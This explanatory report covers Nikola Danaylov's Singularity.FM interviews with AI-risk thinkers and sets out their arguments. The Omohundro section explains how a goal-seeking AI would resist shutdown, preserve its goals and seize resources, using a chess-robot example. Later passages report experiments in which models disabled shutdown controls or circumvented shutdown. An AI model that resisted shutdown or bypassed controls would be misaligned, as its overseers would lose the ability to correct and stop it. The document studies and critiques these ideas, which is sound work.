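# Nikola Danaylov's Singularity.FM interviews with AI risk and safety thinkers

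## What is Singularity.FM, and which guests warned about AI?

Singularity.FM is an interview podcast about technology and the future. Its host, Nikola Danaylov, is a Toronto writer and speaker who usually talks to one guest for about an hour or more. The name refers to the technological singularity, a predicted point at which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and change becomes too fast or strange to foresee. Danaylov began the podcast in June 2010, when few people took that idea seriously. Over the next eight years, his guests included at least ten people who studied the dangers of advanced AI, wrote about them or gave money to reduce them.

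### Danaylov and his podcast

Danaylov grew up behind the Iron Curtain and moved to Canada in 1998, where he studied politics, philosophy and economics at the University of Toronto and then took a master's degree in political science at York University. According to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Nikola Danaylov, M.A*, he became deeply interested in the singularity at York and wrote a paper there on security and machine intelligence, "Hacking Destiny". He gives most of the credit to one book, *The Singularity Is Near*, by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. He says in IEET's *Ray Kurzweil on Singularity 1 on 1* (2012) that he would be neither blogging nor podcasting without it. In 2011 he spent ten weeks at Singularity University, a school that Kurzweil co-founded at NASA's Ames campus in California. His introduction to the subject therefore came from optimists, though he later gave pessimists an hour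 each.

Danaylov has run his website, Singularity Weblog, since 2009 and blogs there as "Socrates". In *"Conversations with the Future" Book Reading* and the book introduction he posted with it, Danaylov (2017) explains the pen name by saying that he wants to set up conversations in which people work out their own view of the future, and at best to act as an "intellectual midwife".

Danaylov's first guest was James Harvey, an Australian poet and self-described mystic who had written a series for the blog calling the technological version of the singularity a "delusional and dangerous fantasy". The interview went out on 27 June 2010. Danaylov (2012), in *James Harvey*, thanks him for taking a chance on a brand-new podcast. The second guest, three days later, was Michael Anissimov of the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that worked on the risks of advanced AI. Danaylov (2010), in *Michael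 Anissimov on Singularity Without Compromise*, admits that interviewing is "an acquired skill" and that he has a long way to go.

The show began as Singularity 1 on 1, which Danaylov also spelled Singularity 1on1. He was still using that name in September 2016 and had switched to Singularity.FM by the end of January 2017. Most episodes run between 46 and 87 minutes, according to Play Podcasts' directory entry, *Singularity.FM*, but some are longer. Danaylov (2022), in *Joscha Bach on AI, Cosmology, Existence and the Bible*, reports speaking with Bach, a cognitive scientist, for two hours. Danaylov (2016), in *Deconstructing Socrates and the Future of Singularity 1on1*, presents this length as a deliberate choice, an "anti-TED" format that contrasts with the short talks at TED conferences.

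Play Podcasts lists 332 episodes and about 340 hours of audio between 2010 and 2026, with a peak of 47 episodes in 2013. Not all of these are interviews by Danaylov, since the numbered list in Singularity.FM's *Singularity Podcast* includes chapters of a book by him, his own talks, and several episodes in which someone else interviews him. In *Nikola Danaylov on Review the Future Podcast* (Danaylov, 2015), the hosts credit him with interviewing 170 experts in five years, which is a firmer number for the early period.

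Listeners have paid for at least part of the show. Danaylov raised money on the crowdfunding sites Indiegogo in 2012 and Konoz in 2016, and his episode pages ask for donations or for monthly support through Patreon.

### The terms his guests used

The word "singularity" comes from mathematics, where it means a point at which a function stops behaving normally. According to a short history on UC Riverside's mathematics site, its use for technology dates to 1958, when the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled talking with John von Neumann about ever-faster progress that seemed to approach "some essential singularity". In 1993, Vernor Vinge, a novelist and later a guest on the show, wrote that he expected people to have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and the human era to end soon afterwards. Danaylov quotes this passage in his own writing on AI.

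Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do the full range of intellectual tasks people can do. The celebrated machines of the podcast's early years were not AGI. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion in 1997, and IBM's Watson won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in February 2011, but neither could have done the other's task. In *Gary Marcus on AI*, Danaylov (2012) lists both among the subjects he discussed with Marcus, a psychologist. At the time, people disagreed about whether such victories were steps towards AGI.

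Superintelligence is AI that goes beyond AGI and is far more capable than people in nearly every intellectual field. The classic argument that AGI would lead to superintelligence comes from the statistician I. J. Good, whom Yampolskiy (2015) quotes at length. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that outdid people at every intellectual activity would also outdo them at designing machines, and could build one better than itself. The better machine could do the same again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first machine to outdo people in this way would be the last invention they need ever make.

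Good's argument leaves open how long the explosion would take. A fast jump from human-level AI to superintelligence is called a hard take-off, and a gradual rise is called a soft take-off. The difference matters a great deal for safety because in a gradual rise people could watch weaker systems go wrong, repair them and try again, while after a fast jump there might be no second attempt.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, which might include a regime that nobody could ever overthrow. A war that killed billions would not qualify if the survivors could rebuild. In Technologist's *Life after Skype*, Jaan Tallinn, one of the guests below, lists both AI and asteroids as existential risks. He says an asteroid big enough to sterilise the planet may arrive every 10 million to 100 million years.

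### Twelve episodes on the dangers of AI

The first two such guests, Anissimov and then Luke Muehlhauser, came from the Singularity Institute, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Anissimov handled its media work and Muehlhauser ran it. In *Luke Muehlhauser*, Danaylov (2012) ranks him among the best and clearest speakers on the show up to then. Hugo de Garis followed in June 2012. He had built artificial brains professionally and foresaw a world war over whether to build godlike machines. Danaylov (2012) says in *Hugo de Garis on AI* that de Garis had always been on the show's wish list.

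Danaylov then recorded four such interviews in under ten months. In August 2013 he invited Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, to bring "some balance" to the show's view of the future. That October he interviewed James Barrat, whose book *Our Final Invention* he had read in advance and thought the most thorough reply yet to Kurzweil's. The book featured the work of Steve Omohundro, who had argued that goal-seeking AI systems would tend to protect themselves, and Omohundro was on the show by January. Danaylov (2014) says in *Stuart Armstrong* that he invited Armstrong after they sat on a futurist panel together. He found these guests partly through his reading and partly through people he knew, and one guest led to the next.

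Danaylov's second interview with Yampolskiy, *Roman Yampolskiy on Artificial Superintelligence* (Danaylov, 2015), came out the same year as Yampolskiy's book on that topic. *Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn on AI and the Singularity* (Danaylov, 2016) features a different sort of guest, a programmer who had begun funding research on existential risk. The last three episodes came out within a three-month period in 2018.

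| Date posted | Guest | Role at the time | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2010 | Michael Anissimov | Media director, Singularity Institute; a fundraising director at the Lifeboat Foundation | Not stated |
| 16 January 2012 | Luke Muehlhauser | Executive director, Singularity Institute | 56 min |
| 27 June 2012 | Hugo de Garis | Retired; former director of the Artificial Brain Lab, Xiamen University | 90 min |
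| 15 August 2013 | Roman Yampolskiy (first) | Assistant professor and head of the cybersecurity laboratory, University of Louisville | Not stated |
| 1 October 2013 | James Barrat | Documentary film-maker; author of *Our Final Invention* | 70 min |
| 30 January 2014 | Steve Omohundro | President of Self-Aware Systems, a think tank in Palo Alto | 1 hour |
| 27 May 2014 | Stuart Armstrong | Research fellow, Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | Not stated |
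| 7 September 2015 | Roman Yampolskiy (second) | Associate professor, Louisville; research adviser to MIRI | 1 hour |
| 17 April 2016 | Jaan Tallinn | Skype co-founder; co-founder of the Future of Life Institute and of Cambridge's centre for existential risk | 75 min |
| 15 June 2018 | Max Tegmark | Physicist, MIT; president of the Future of Life Institute | 90 min |
| 31 August 2018 | Roman Yampolskiy (third) | Associate professor, Louisville; former research adviser to MIRI | 80 min |
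| 13 September 2018 | Stuart Russell | Professor of computer science, Berkeley; co-author of the field's standard textbook | 90 min |

The dates are when Danaylov posted the episodes. He recorded some of them days or weeks earlier, and he spoke to de Garis "a few weeks" before posting the page.

The twelve episodes in the table are a small part of Singularity.FM's output. Of the fifty episodes numbered 184 to 233 in its *Singularity Podcast*, only four are in the table (Tallinn, Tegmark, Yampolskiy's third and Russell). At least five of the fifty are about ageing and health, including one with Liz Parrish, the head of a biotechnology company who tried a gene therapy on herself. Three are with science-fiction novelists. Others deal with transhumanism, the movement that wants to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and death, and one guest, Richard Jones, argued against it.

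The number of AI-risk episodes depends on how strictly one defines them. Calum Chace, author of *Surviving AI*, and the astronomer Martin Rees, who is associated with the Cambridge centre, both appear between episodes 184 and 233 and could arguably be in the table. Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, is missing because he agreed to a date and then cancelled at the last moment. According to a Singularity Weblog post on Bostrom's TED talk, Danaylov was still hoping to interview him after more than four years of asking.

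Danaylov also interviewed people who thought these warnings were wrong. Noam Chomsky's episode, titled "The Singularity is Science Fiction!", went up four days after Barrat's. *Peter Voss on AI* (Danaylov, 2014) is an hour-long interview with an entrepreneur who was trying to build AGI and expected it to be good for humanity. A week earlier, the blog had published an essay in which a contributor called AI-risk analysts the biggest risk of all. Anyone who followed the show in those months heard the warning as one opinion among several, and not clearly as the show's own position.

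### What survives of the interviews, and the show in 2026

Danaylov published these conversations as audio, and most of them also as video. He warns that the Russell video is among the worst he has put out, because of a bad internet connection, and suggests the audio instead. Each interview has a page on his site that introduces the guest and lists the subjects discussed.

Those lists are useful but give little detail. Danaylov records, for instance, that he and Omohundro covered "provably safe mathematical systems", but not what either man said about them. For Muehlhauser, Armstrong and Tegmark he also copied out a favourite quotation. The pages for de Garis, Barrat, Omohundro, Tallinn, Russell and all three Yampolskiy interviews have none, so a reader without the recordings has to go to the guests' own books and papers for the reasoning behind the listed subjects. Some episode titles look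 like quotations ("Every Technology Has Both Negative and Positive Effects!" for Yampolskiy's first), but Danaylov doesn't mark them as the guest's words.

He has also edited the pages since publishing them. The Anissimov page has a modification date of December 2021, and the Muehlhauser page has one of July 2024. Pages from 2012 ask for support on Patreon, which didn't exist until 2013. These edits are probably routine maintenance. The de Garis page can be partly checked against an archived copy of the video, which Singularity Weblog (2012) uploaded on 26 June, a day before the date on the page. The video's description opens with the same words as the page.

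*Conversations with the Future* (Danaylov, 2017) presents "21 Visions for the 21st Century" from the podcast in 502 pages, though its introduction mentions 20 visionaries. The book is a weaker record than it sounds, since Danaylov says in the introduction that the chapters are not transcripts and that he cut and edited the interviews to fit. He names none of the 20 there or on the sales page, *Buy The Book*. It is unconfirmed whether the book includes any of the twelve interviews in the table.

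After Russell, the show moved to other subjects. Episodes 228 to 283, which run into 2021, include sceptics about progress towards AGI, such as Marcus and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, and critics of existing harms, such as Cathy O'Neil on big data and democracy. None of the episode titles mentions superintelligence escaping human control. Danaylov turned to a book about storytelling, *ReWriting the Human Story*, which he released chapter by chapter as episodes.

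The podcast is still running in 2026, at roughly one episode a month. The newest episode on Singularity Weblog's home page is with the futurist Julia Lampert, on how businesses and nations should redesign themselves around AI. An index the site updated in July lists recent conversations with the writers Steven Kotler and Peter Leyden, and essays by Danaylov on why intelligence without wisdom is not enough. That summer he also offered a paid course of eight live lectures on machine learning and the singularity, with Thomas Hamelryck.

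## Why did de Garis, Barrat and Omohundro think advanced AI was dangerous?

De Garis, Barrat and Omohundro appeared on the show between June 2012 and January 2014. All three expected machines to outgrow human intelligence, but they saw different dangers. De Garis mostly feared that people would harm one another over the machines. Barrat feared the machines themselves and the haste of the companies and armies building them. Omohundro tried to explain why a machine with a harmless goal would do harm, and Barrat's case relies heavily on his explanation. Danaylov's episode pages list only subjects, so the reasoning below comes from what the guests wrote or said elsewhere and may differ in detail from what they said on the show.

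### De Garis: a war over whether to build artilects

De Garis uses the word "artilect", from "artificial intellect", for a machine vastly more intelligent than people. Danaylov's list of topics for the de Garis episode includes the hardware and software that AI would need, "species dominance" as the major issue of the century, and humanity's chances under a fast or slow take-off.

De Garis starts with hardware in *The Artilect War*, a paper from about 2008. The brain has about 100 billion neurons with 10,000 connections each, and each connection carries at most about 10 bits per second, for a total of 10¹⁶. He expected engineers to store one bit on a single atom by about 2020, so that a hand-held machine could process 10⁴⁰ bits per second. No such machine existed in 2020. He also admits that speed doesn't amount to intelligence, since he thought the supercomputers of his day were close to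 the brain's rate but still far from intelligent. He expected neuroscience to supply what was missing. His argument about war doesn't depend on these figures, only on machines visibly improving every year.

As they improve, de Garis argues, people will start to ask whether anyone should set a limit, and will split into camps. Cosmists want to build artilects, which they see as the next step in evolution and almost as gods. Terrans want to stop them, because an artilect might decide to wipe people out. Cyborgists want to become artilects themselves by adding components to their own brains. The Terrans reason that killing a few million Cosmists would be better than risking billions of human lives, and that they must strike first because it will be too late to fight artilects once they exist. The Cosmists will foresee this and will have armed themselves. De Garis estimates the number of deaths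 by extending a curve from about 1 million in the Napoleonic Wars through 20 million in the First World War to between 50 and 100 million in the Second. By the late 21st century it reaches billions, which he calls "gigadeath".

De Garis makes two separate claims. The first is that artilects might harm people. They might regard people as pests, or they might leave the planet and ignore them. Nobody could know beforehand, because engineers would have evolved their circuits by trial and selection. The second claim, which he predicts outright, is that people will fight a war over whether to take that chance. The war could start before anyone finishes an artilect, and even if the machines wouldn't be hostile, because it depends on enough people believing that somebody is about to finish one.

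De Garis's argument is weak where it moves from disagreement to war. His evidence of disagreement is that when he asked audiences after his talks to vote on whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk, they usually split between 60/40 and 40/60. But these were people who had come to hear him, and they were voting on something remote. Countries have also lived with even splits over abortion or nuclear power for decades without a civil war. De Garis would answer that the stakes are higher this time and that waiting would be too dangerous for the Terrans. Fear of waiting is a real motive for war, and the same fear tempts states into preventive wars.

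The Terrans would need an army to strike first, but de Garis expects the American and Chinese defence ministries to be firmly Cosmist, because neither can let the other get ahead. In his account, the Terrans get round this by seizing a world government, which he thinks will probably exist by mid-century. It's hard to see how a world government and an arms race between two hostile powers fit into the same few decades. On his premises, a war between states over who gets the machines first seems at least as likely, and a treaty is also possible. The curve of war deaths doesn't help with this, because it shows how many people big wars killed, not how likely the next one is.

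Some Cyborgists propose avoiding war by having everyone merge with machines, which would leave no Terrans to fight. De Garis replies that Terrans would see little difference between an advanced cyborg and an artilect, and that seeing cyborgs in daily life would hasten their first strike. He may be right if the change is sudden and only a few people merge. If it came slowly and most people liked it, the Terrans would dwindle before they had a reason to strike.

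De Garis never argued for stopping AI work immediately. In *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?*, an essay published on Writings by Ray Kurzweil, he expects brain-like computers to be too useful to suppress for about 30 years, and says the longer term keeps him awake at night. He was building artificial brains himself and describes himself as deeply ambivalent.

In 2026, de Garis was still torn between the grandeur of such minds and the danger. Lifeboat Foundation's *Are We the Bootloader for Superintelligence?* (2026) summarises a 90-minute interview in which he still describes a possible war between the Cosmists and the Terrans. Current AI impresses him so much that he treats it almost as an intellectual companion. According to the Lifeboat Foundation, he doubts that people can guarantee lasting control over machines that keep improving themselves. This doubt concerns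 the machines rather than the Terrans, so his argument now relies more on the claim he once left as a possibility.

### Barrat: a black box in the hands of companies and armies

Barrat came to AI through film-making. In 2000 he interviewed Kurzweil, the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke for a television documentary about *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Kurzweil and Brooks were optimists, but Clarke told him that intelligence would win out and that people would probably have to compete with superintelligent machines to survive. In Smithsonian magazine's *What Happens When Artificial Intelligence Turns On Us?*, Barrat recalls that this went against everything he had thought about AI, and that he then began to interview experts. *James Barrat on the Singularity, AI and Our Final Invention* (Danaylov, 2013) lists his change from optimist to pessimist among the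 episode's subjects.

The central idea of Barrat's book *Our Final Invention* is that people steer the future because they are the most intelligent creatures on the planet, so anything more intelligent would steer it instead. It isn't clear whether the idea came from Barrat or Clarke. Barrat told Smithsonian magazine that he had realised this himself and that Clarke hadn't been specific. Twelve years after the book, in *How To Maintain Dominance Over Artificial Intelligence*, Barrat quotes the idea in almost the same words as something Clarke told him.

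The idea that a more intelligent species would be in charge doesn't show that it would be dangerous, because it might use its power well. Barrat draws on Omohundro's work to argue for the danger. He says machines that pursue a goal will look for energy and money to pursue it with, will try to avoid being unplugged, and will "beg, borrow, steal and worse" along the way.

Barrat also sees AI as more like ballistic missiles than video games, according to the episode page, which doesn't give his reasons. He told Smithsonian magazine that advanced AI resembles nuclear fission because people can put either to very good or very bad use, and the missile comparison probably rests on the same idea. Armies pay for missiles, rivals develop them in secret, and one failure can kill a great many people, whereas a bad video game only disappoints its buyers until the studio fixes it. Barrat says his own contribution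 is the argument that people will misuse AI long before it reaches human level. He cites the American National Security Agency's mining of phone and email records and the 56 nations that he says were developing battlefield robots. As remedies, he wanted a body something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, with companies as partners, and a meeting like the one at Asilomar in the 1970s, where researchers on recombinant DNA paused their work and agreed on safety rules.

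Danaylov lists Barrat's explanation of why true intelligence is an unpredictable "black box". Barrat later applied the phrase to generative AI, saying that people can see the training data and the output, but even the designers can't explain what happens in between, and larger models pick up skills that nobody programmed. He overstates how little can be explained, since researchers can trace parts of what a model computes, but nobody can predict everything a model will do by examining its insides. This makes safety hard to check, but it doesn't by itself make harm likely. People can't predict each move of a strong chess program either, but they know roughly how the game will end.

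Few people in the field worried. Danaylov lists "the positive bias in the singularity community" as a subject, and in the Smithsonian interview Barrat blames several things, including military contracts that make researchers avoid political questions, and "normalcy bias", the habit of not reacting to a disaster in the making. Such explanations can't show which side is right, because they can also be applied to those who warn of danger. An author with a frightening book to sell has his own reasons to see it.

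Barrat has a better answer to Kurzweil, who expects people to merge with AI, making superintelligence partly human and therefore safe. Barrat replies that people aren't reliably safe, and that nobody knows how a great increase in intelligence would affect a person's ethics. He adds that people have a biological basis for aggression, which machines lack and which merging might multiply. De Garis also rejected merging, because it would provoke the Terrans, but Barrat's objection holds even if nobody opposes it.

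Scientific American's reviewer discloses that he knows Barrat, that *Our Final Invention* cites his research and that he advises MIRI without pay. He praises the book as a clear introduction and a welcome counterweight to Kurzweil, but he is less certain of the danger than Barrat. "Barrat is convinced that we're headed for trouble. I'm not so sure," he writes. Most AI researchers at the time dismissed the idea of an AI takeover, and his own 2009 study had found even AGI researchers divided. He still takes the warning seriously, because a risk more probable than a major asteroid impact deserves at least as much attention as asteroids get. He calls the book "quite weak" on solutions, which by his count get about half a chapter.

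Barrat's second book on the subject, *The Intelligence Explosion*, came out on 16 September 2025. In it he applies the old argument to ChatGPT and its successors, and adds concerns about the facts they invent, their use in surveillance and the race between companies to reach AGI. Kirkus Reviews calls the book "gripping" and recommends its notes. Publishers Weekly finds few alternative views in it and concludes that it "frightens more than it convinces". Barrat is gloomier than before and says he doesn't "think we're going to make it".

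In the 2025 summary, he gives the example of an AI that eliminates cancer by eliminating people, and adds that AI has never demonstrated common sense. This is out of date, because current models usually understand what a person means by such a request. A more troubling version of the argument, which Omohundro had worked out by 2008, is that a machine could understand what we mean and have no reason to care.

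### Omohundro: why a chess machine would resist the off switch

In *Steve Omohundro*, Danaylov (2014) mentions the "AI drives" when introducing his guest, but the subjects he lists are rational decision-making, provably safe systems, "AI scaffolding" and hard and soft take-offs. The drives come from *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), a paper printed in conference proceedings in February 2008. By "drives", Omohundro means tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", not feelings or instincts.

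Omohundro starts with any system that picks the actions most likely to achieve its goal. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a talk on the paper, Omohundro (2009) says it makes no difference whether engineers build the system from neural networks, theorem provers or anything else. He then derives the drives one after another.

Self-improvement comes first. Improving an algorithm takes resources once, but the system benefits for as long as it runs, so the improvement is worth making for almost any goal. If the designers put up barriers, the system will treat them as another problem to solve, perhaps by building a second system to do what it is not allowed to do itself.

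A system that rewrites itself has to know exactly what it is trying to achieve, or a small mistake could ruin its future. Omohundro thinks this pushes it towards an explicit utility function, a rule that scores outcomes. For each action, the system multiplies the score of every possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results, then takes the action with the highest total. He cites a theorem from economics, which he takes to show that an agent choosing in any other way can lose resources without gaining anything. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will keep buying tickets and never end up better off.

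A system will try to preserve its goals because it judges every change by the goals it has now. A machine whose goal is to play chess will resist being changed to value checkers too, since it would then play less chess. Omohundro allows for exceptions. A system might delete part of its utility function to save storage, or adopt revenge as a goal to make its threats credible. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he adds that a system might accept new goals if it would otherwise be destroyed.

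Self-protection and resource acquisition are the easiest to explain. A chess machine can't win games if it is switched off, and more computing power and money would help it win more. A utility function that covers only chess assigns no penalty to theft or to harming someone who tries to unplug the machine.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a chess machine scores one point per win. Its expected score is 10 if its owner switches it off tomorrow and 1,000 if the owner leaves it running. It can prevent the switch-off, but would lose 50 wins in the time this took. Preventing it therefore scores 950, and allowing it scores 10. Even a 2 per cent chance of success would be worth taking if failure left it with no wins, because 2 per cent of 950 is 19. If only today's games counted, the machine would get its 10 wins either way and gain nothing by resisting. If future games still counted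 but resisting lost it 1,000 points, resistance would score minus 50, and the machine would let the owner switch it off.

So the drive depends on what the designers wrote into the score, and Omohundro doubts that they can fix it one prohibition at a time. In an essay on the site of his think tank, Self-Aware Systems, he imagines that the chess robot has discovered money and begun to rob people at cash machines. Its designers make it averse to being within ten feet of a cash machine, so it robs people from just beyond that distance. They forbid it to take things by force, so it hires someone else to do it.

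Omohundro's own remedy, which he discussed with Danaylov, is called scaffolding. A half-built stone arch falls down, so ancient builders built the arch on a wooden form and removed the wood once the stones could hold each other up. In *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward*, Omohundro (2013) proposes developing AI in the same way, through a series of systems that are each mathematically proven safe. The first ones would be deliberately weak. They would place little value on anything outside a fixed pool of resources and a high value on shutting down in specified circumstances, and they would need human approval before changing themselves. People would use them to model human values and to prove the safety of slightly less restricted successors, then repeat the process with those. He told Faggella (2015), in *Designing AI Infrastructures that Sustain the Human Race*, that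 the aim is "a very high confidence of safety" at every stage. He was more hopeful than Yampolskiy, who argues that nobody can make AI fully safe.

In the abstract of his December 2012 Oxford talk, also on the Self-Aware Systems site, Omohundro acknowledges that the plan is limited because proofs are "only as good as the models" of the hardware and software behind them. The plan also assumes that everyone builds systems in the right order, and he concedes that someone would have to detect dangerous systems early, which might mean pervasive surveillance. Developers haven't followed the plan. They train the strongest current systems on huge amounts of data, and nobody has proved that any of them is safe.

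### Do the drives show up in current models?

Omohundro was used to hostility. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016), he recalls audience members standing up, red in the face, and shouting that economics doesn't describe intelligence, though his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with the idea.

*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"*, a blog post from the Dutch research project Responsible Intelligent Systems, makes a more careful objection. It points out that a chess program searches only among chess moves. "Stop the owner" isn't a move, so the program can't choose it, however much computing power it gets. This is right about ordinary chess programs, and Omohundro's chess example glosses over this limit. But the blogger grants that a program with options beyond the board could be expected to find the tactics Omohundro describes. Companies now give AI agents a terminal,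 files and access to other people's systems, so the objection mostly no longer applies to those agents.

The philosopher David Thorstad has a better objection to Omohundro's idea, which later writers call instrumental convergence, that a few subgoals, such as staying in operation, help with a wide range of final goals. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) accepts for the sake of argument that survival helps with many goals taken singly. But he argues that an agent may have many goals at once, including respect for what people want, and these may outweigh survival. Predicting that an agent would resist shutdown therefore requires knowing what its goals are and how much each counts. Predicting a catastrophe also requires showing that the agent would resist even when continuing to operate would ruin the world, including most of the things it might want. In a companion paper,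 *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026), he finds that neither the informal arguments nor the mathematical theorems establish this.

Omohundro can accept a good deal of this, since his qualifier "unless explicitly counteracted" already allows for goals that outweigh the drives. They disagree mainly about how likely developers are to get those other goals and their weights right. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), the philosopher Gallow attacks the convergence thesis but still finds a bias towards preserving one's desires and keeping choices open. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) concludes that the claim about power has some truth but may not predict much, except for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power.

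In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tested what models do by giving ten of them seven office-like jobs in a computer terminal. In one job, the agent had to save a training run that was about to hit a cost limit. It could follow the official route, exporting its work and asking for an extension, or take a shortcut by disabling the shutdown controls. Each job had eight versions, which varied whether anyone was watching, how much was at stake, whether the rules forbade the shortcut, and whether the official route worked. Each model attempted every version three times, for a total of 1,680 runs.

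The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 per cent. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these cases. They took it in 17 per cent of their runs, compared with about 2 per cent for the other eight models together. Blocking the official route raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points over the ordinary version, or about 33 more cases in 210 runs, while telling the models that success was critical had no comparable effect. This fits Omohundro's claim that the usefulness of a shortcut matters, but it is far from the behaviour of a chess robot that would do anything to reach its goal. The study can't show why a model took a shortcut, and some of the shortcuts, such as borrowing a colleague's better account, are only loosely related to the drives Omohundro describes.

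Tests of shutdown alone have produced higher figures. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three of the most capable models circumvented the shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. When the instructions told them to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 0 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 2 per cent for its o3, but only to 72 per cent for xAI's Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then told three leading models exactly how to comply, and the resistance disappeared. For those models, at least, much of the resistance seems to have come from confusion over which instruction took priority. Thorstad adds that no run of the experiment put anything important at risk.

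## What did Roman Yampolskiy argue in his three interviews?

Yampolskiy, who runs a cybersecurity laboratory in Louisville, spoke to Danaylov about AI in 2013, 2015 and 2018. He began by trying to make advanced AI safe, came to doubt that anyone could, and now wants a permanent ban on superintelligence. Danaylov's pages again list only the topics discussed, so the reasoning below comes from Yampolskiy's papers and essays, and from transcripts of his interviews with other hosts.

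### 2013: brute force and Asimov's laws

Danaylov (2013), in *Roman Yampolskiy*, lists Yampolskiy's disagreement with Marvin Minsky about how much progress AI research had made as one of the interview's subjects. Minsky, a founder of the field who also appeared on the show, had long complained that it was making little progress. Yampolskiy was probably more impressed, since the list also mentions his love of "brute force".

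Brute force means trying every option and keeping the best one. It is attractive because it requires no insight into the problem. In Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety, Possible Minds, and Simulated Worlds* (2018), Yampolskiy explains that brute force always finds the best answer, but that many problems have too many options for any computer to try. For example, a driver with 20 deliveries could make them in about 2.4 billion billion orders.

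Training a neural network isn't brute force in this strict sense, but it also uses computing power to get results that nobody could have got by writing rules. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, from June 2024, Yampolskiy thinks developers can make systems more capable just by spending more on computing, but he sees no such shortcut for safety. He says giving MIRI ten times the money wouldn't produce ten times the safety.

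He and Danaylov also discussed the Laws of Robotics from Isaac Asimov's science fiction. The first law forbids a robot to injure a person or, through inaction, let one come to harm. In *Artificial intelligence safety engineering*, Yampolskiy had already rejected the general idea of giving machines moral rules. He calls it misguided to let machines make ethical decisions, and challenges researchers to build systems that can prove they are safe even while improving themselves.

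Yampolskiy objected, in an interview with the Future of Life Institute, that every ethical system backfires in some cases. A machine that set out to prevent human suffering might decide that the best way was to have no humans. His interviewer, Lucas Perry, replied that this machine would have the wrong values. Perry added that even a perfectly obedient machine would carry out the ethics of whoever gave it orders, so people couldn't avoid the question for ever. Yampolskiy conceded that he had no solution of his own.

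The last subject on the 2013 list is whether the take-off would be soft or hard. In an essay he had posted that May, Yampolskiy wrote that people generally assumed an intelligence explosion would come shortly after machines began to improve themselves, which is closer to a hard take-off. He had also worked on confining an AI while people studied it, which he considered useful for a time but not a lasting solution.

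### 2015: is it unethical to build AGI?

In his May 2013 essay, *Is Artificial Superintelligence Research Ethical?*, Yampolskiy argues that AGI research is unethical. The essay is much harsher than the mild title of the 2013 episode, "Every Technology Has Both Negative and Positive Effects!" Danaylov lists the essay's claim among the subjects of their second interview.

By then Yampolskiy had published his book. In his announcement, *Artificial Superintelligence* (2015), he promises a survey of proposed ways to control AI and a definition of "AI safety engineering", a field between AI and computer security. The blogger Peter (2015), in a review also titled *Artificial Superintelligence*, found the book strange and fairly entertaining, but had hoped for a better sense of which kinds of software were likely to work.

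Yampolskiy makes an ethical case for restricting AGI research. He argues that an AGI could solve any kind of problem and improve itself, so it could outcompete people at everything, which would make humankind "unnecessary and so subject to extinction". An AGI might also be conscious, in which case experiments on it could make it suffer. Society already bans or restricts research that harms its subjects, such as human cloning and some work on great apes, and it has moratoriums on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. He concludes that AGI research belongs in the same category. He proposes that boards of experts review AI projects, as boards now review medical research. Work on a limited task, such as sorting mail, could go ahead. Work that might lead to uncontrolled AGI would lose its funding or face a partial or complete ban, with an exception for research on safety.

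Yampolskiy moves too quickly from "unnecessary" to "subject to extinction". Cars made horses unnecessary for transport, and there are far fewer horses now, but people didn't exterminate them. His argument needs a reason for machines to remove people, such as Omohundro's basic AI drives. He also quotes Ted Kaczynski, the mathematician turned bomber, who thought people would gradually come to depend on machines so much that switching them off "would amount to suicide". Kaczynski's scenario is more plausible because it doesn't require a hostile machine, but it leads to a permanent loss of control, not necessarily to anyone's death.

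His claim about suffering is harder to judge. He has proposed a test for machine experience, which he describes in Clearer Thinking's *Superintelligence and Consciousness* (2021). The tester shows a system new optical illusions and asks multiple-choice questions about what it sees. If it keeps picking the effects that people report, without having learned them beforehand, Yampolskiy concludes that it has experiences. Some neural networks already respond to illusions as people do, and he thinks they are conscious in a rudimentary way. The host, Spencer Greenberg, doubted this, because a network turns inputs into outputs and could give the human answer without feeling anything. Greenberg's objection seems right, but it shows only that the test can't establish whether a system has experiences. The risk that machines could suffer remains, and it would be a reason for caution.

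It would also be a reason for caution in safety research, which Yampolskiy exempts, because a conscious machine could suffer just as much in a safety experiment as in any other. Another problem with the exemption is that safety work can also make AI more capable. Yampolskiy himself pointed out on the Lex Fridman Podcast that if researchers learned to explain how a network works, the system could use the explanation to improve itself.

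The comparison with banned research is stronger, but a review board would have to recognise which projects were dangerous. In 2013, a program that predicted the next word of a text would have looked like limited work. In 2024, Yampolskiy told Fridman that GPT-4, which grew out of such programs, was "well beyond narrow AI".

He also had a better ethical argument by then. He told Fridman that building superintelligence is an experiment on 8 billion people who haven't agreed to it. They couldn't give informed consent even if they wanted to, because nobody can tell them what would happen. This argument doesn't depend on extinction being likely or on machines being conscious. But it proves too much if it applies to every risky technology, since the whole world didn't consent to cars either. Fridman brought up cars to show that people can weigh a technology's deaths against its benefits. Yampolskiy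 answered that they need data to do so, and that they have none for an unpredictable system.

### 2018: "safer" but not "safe"

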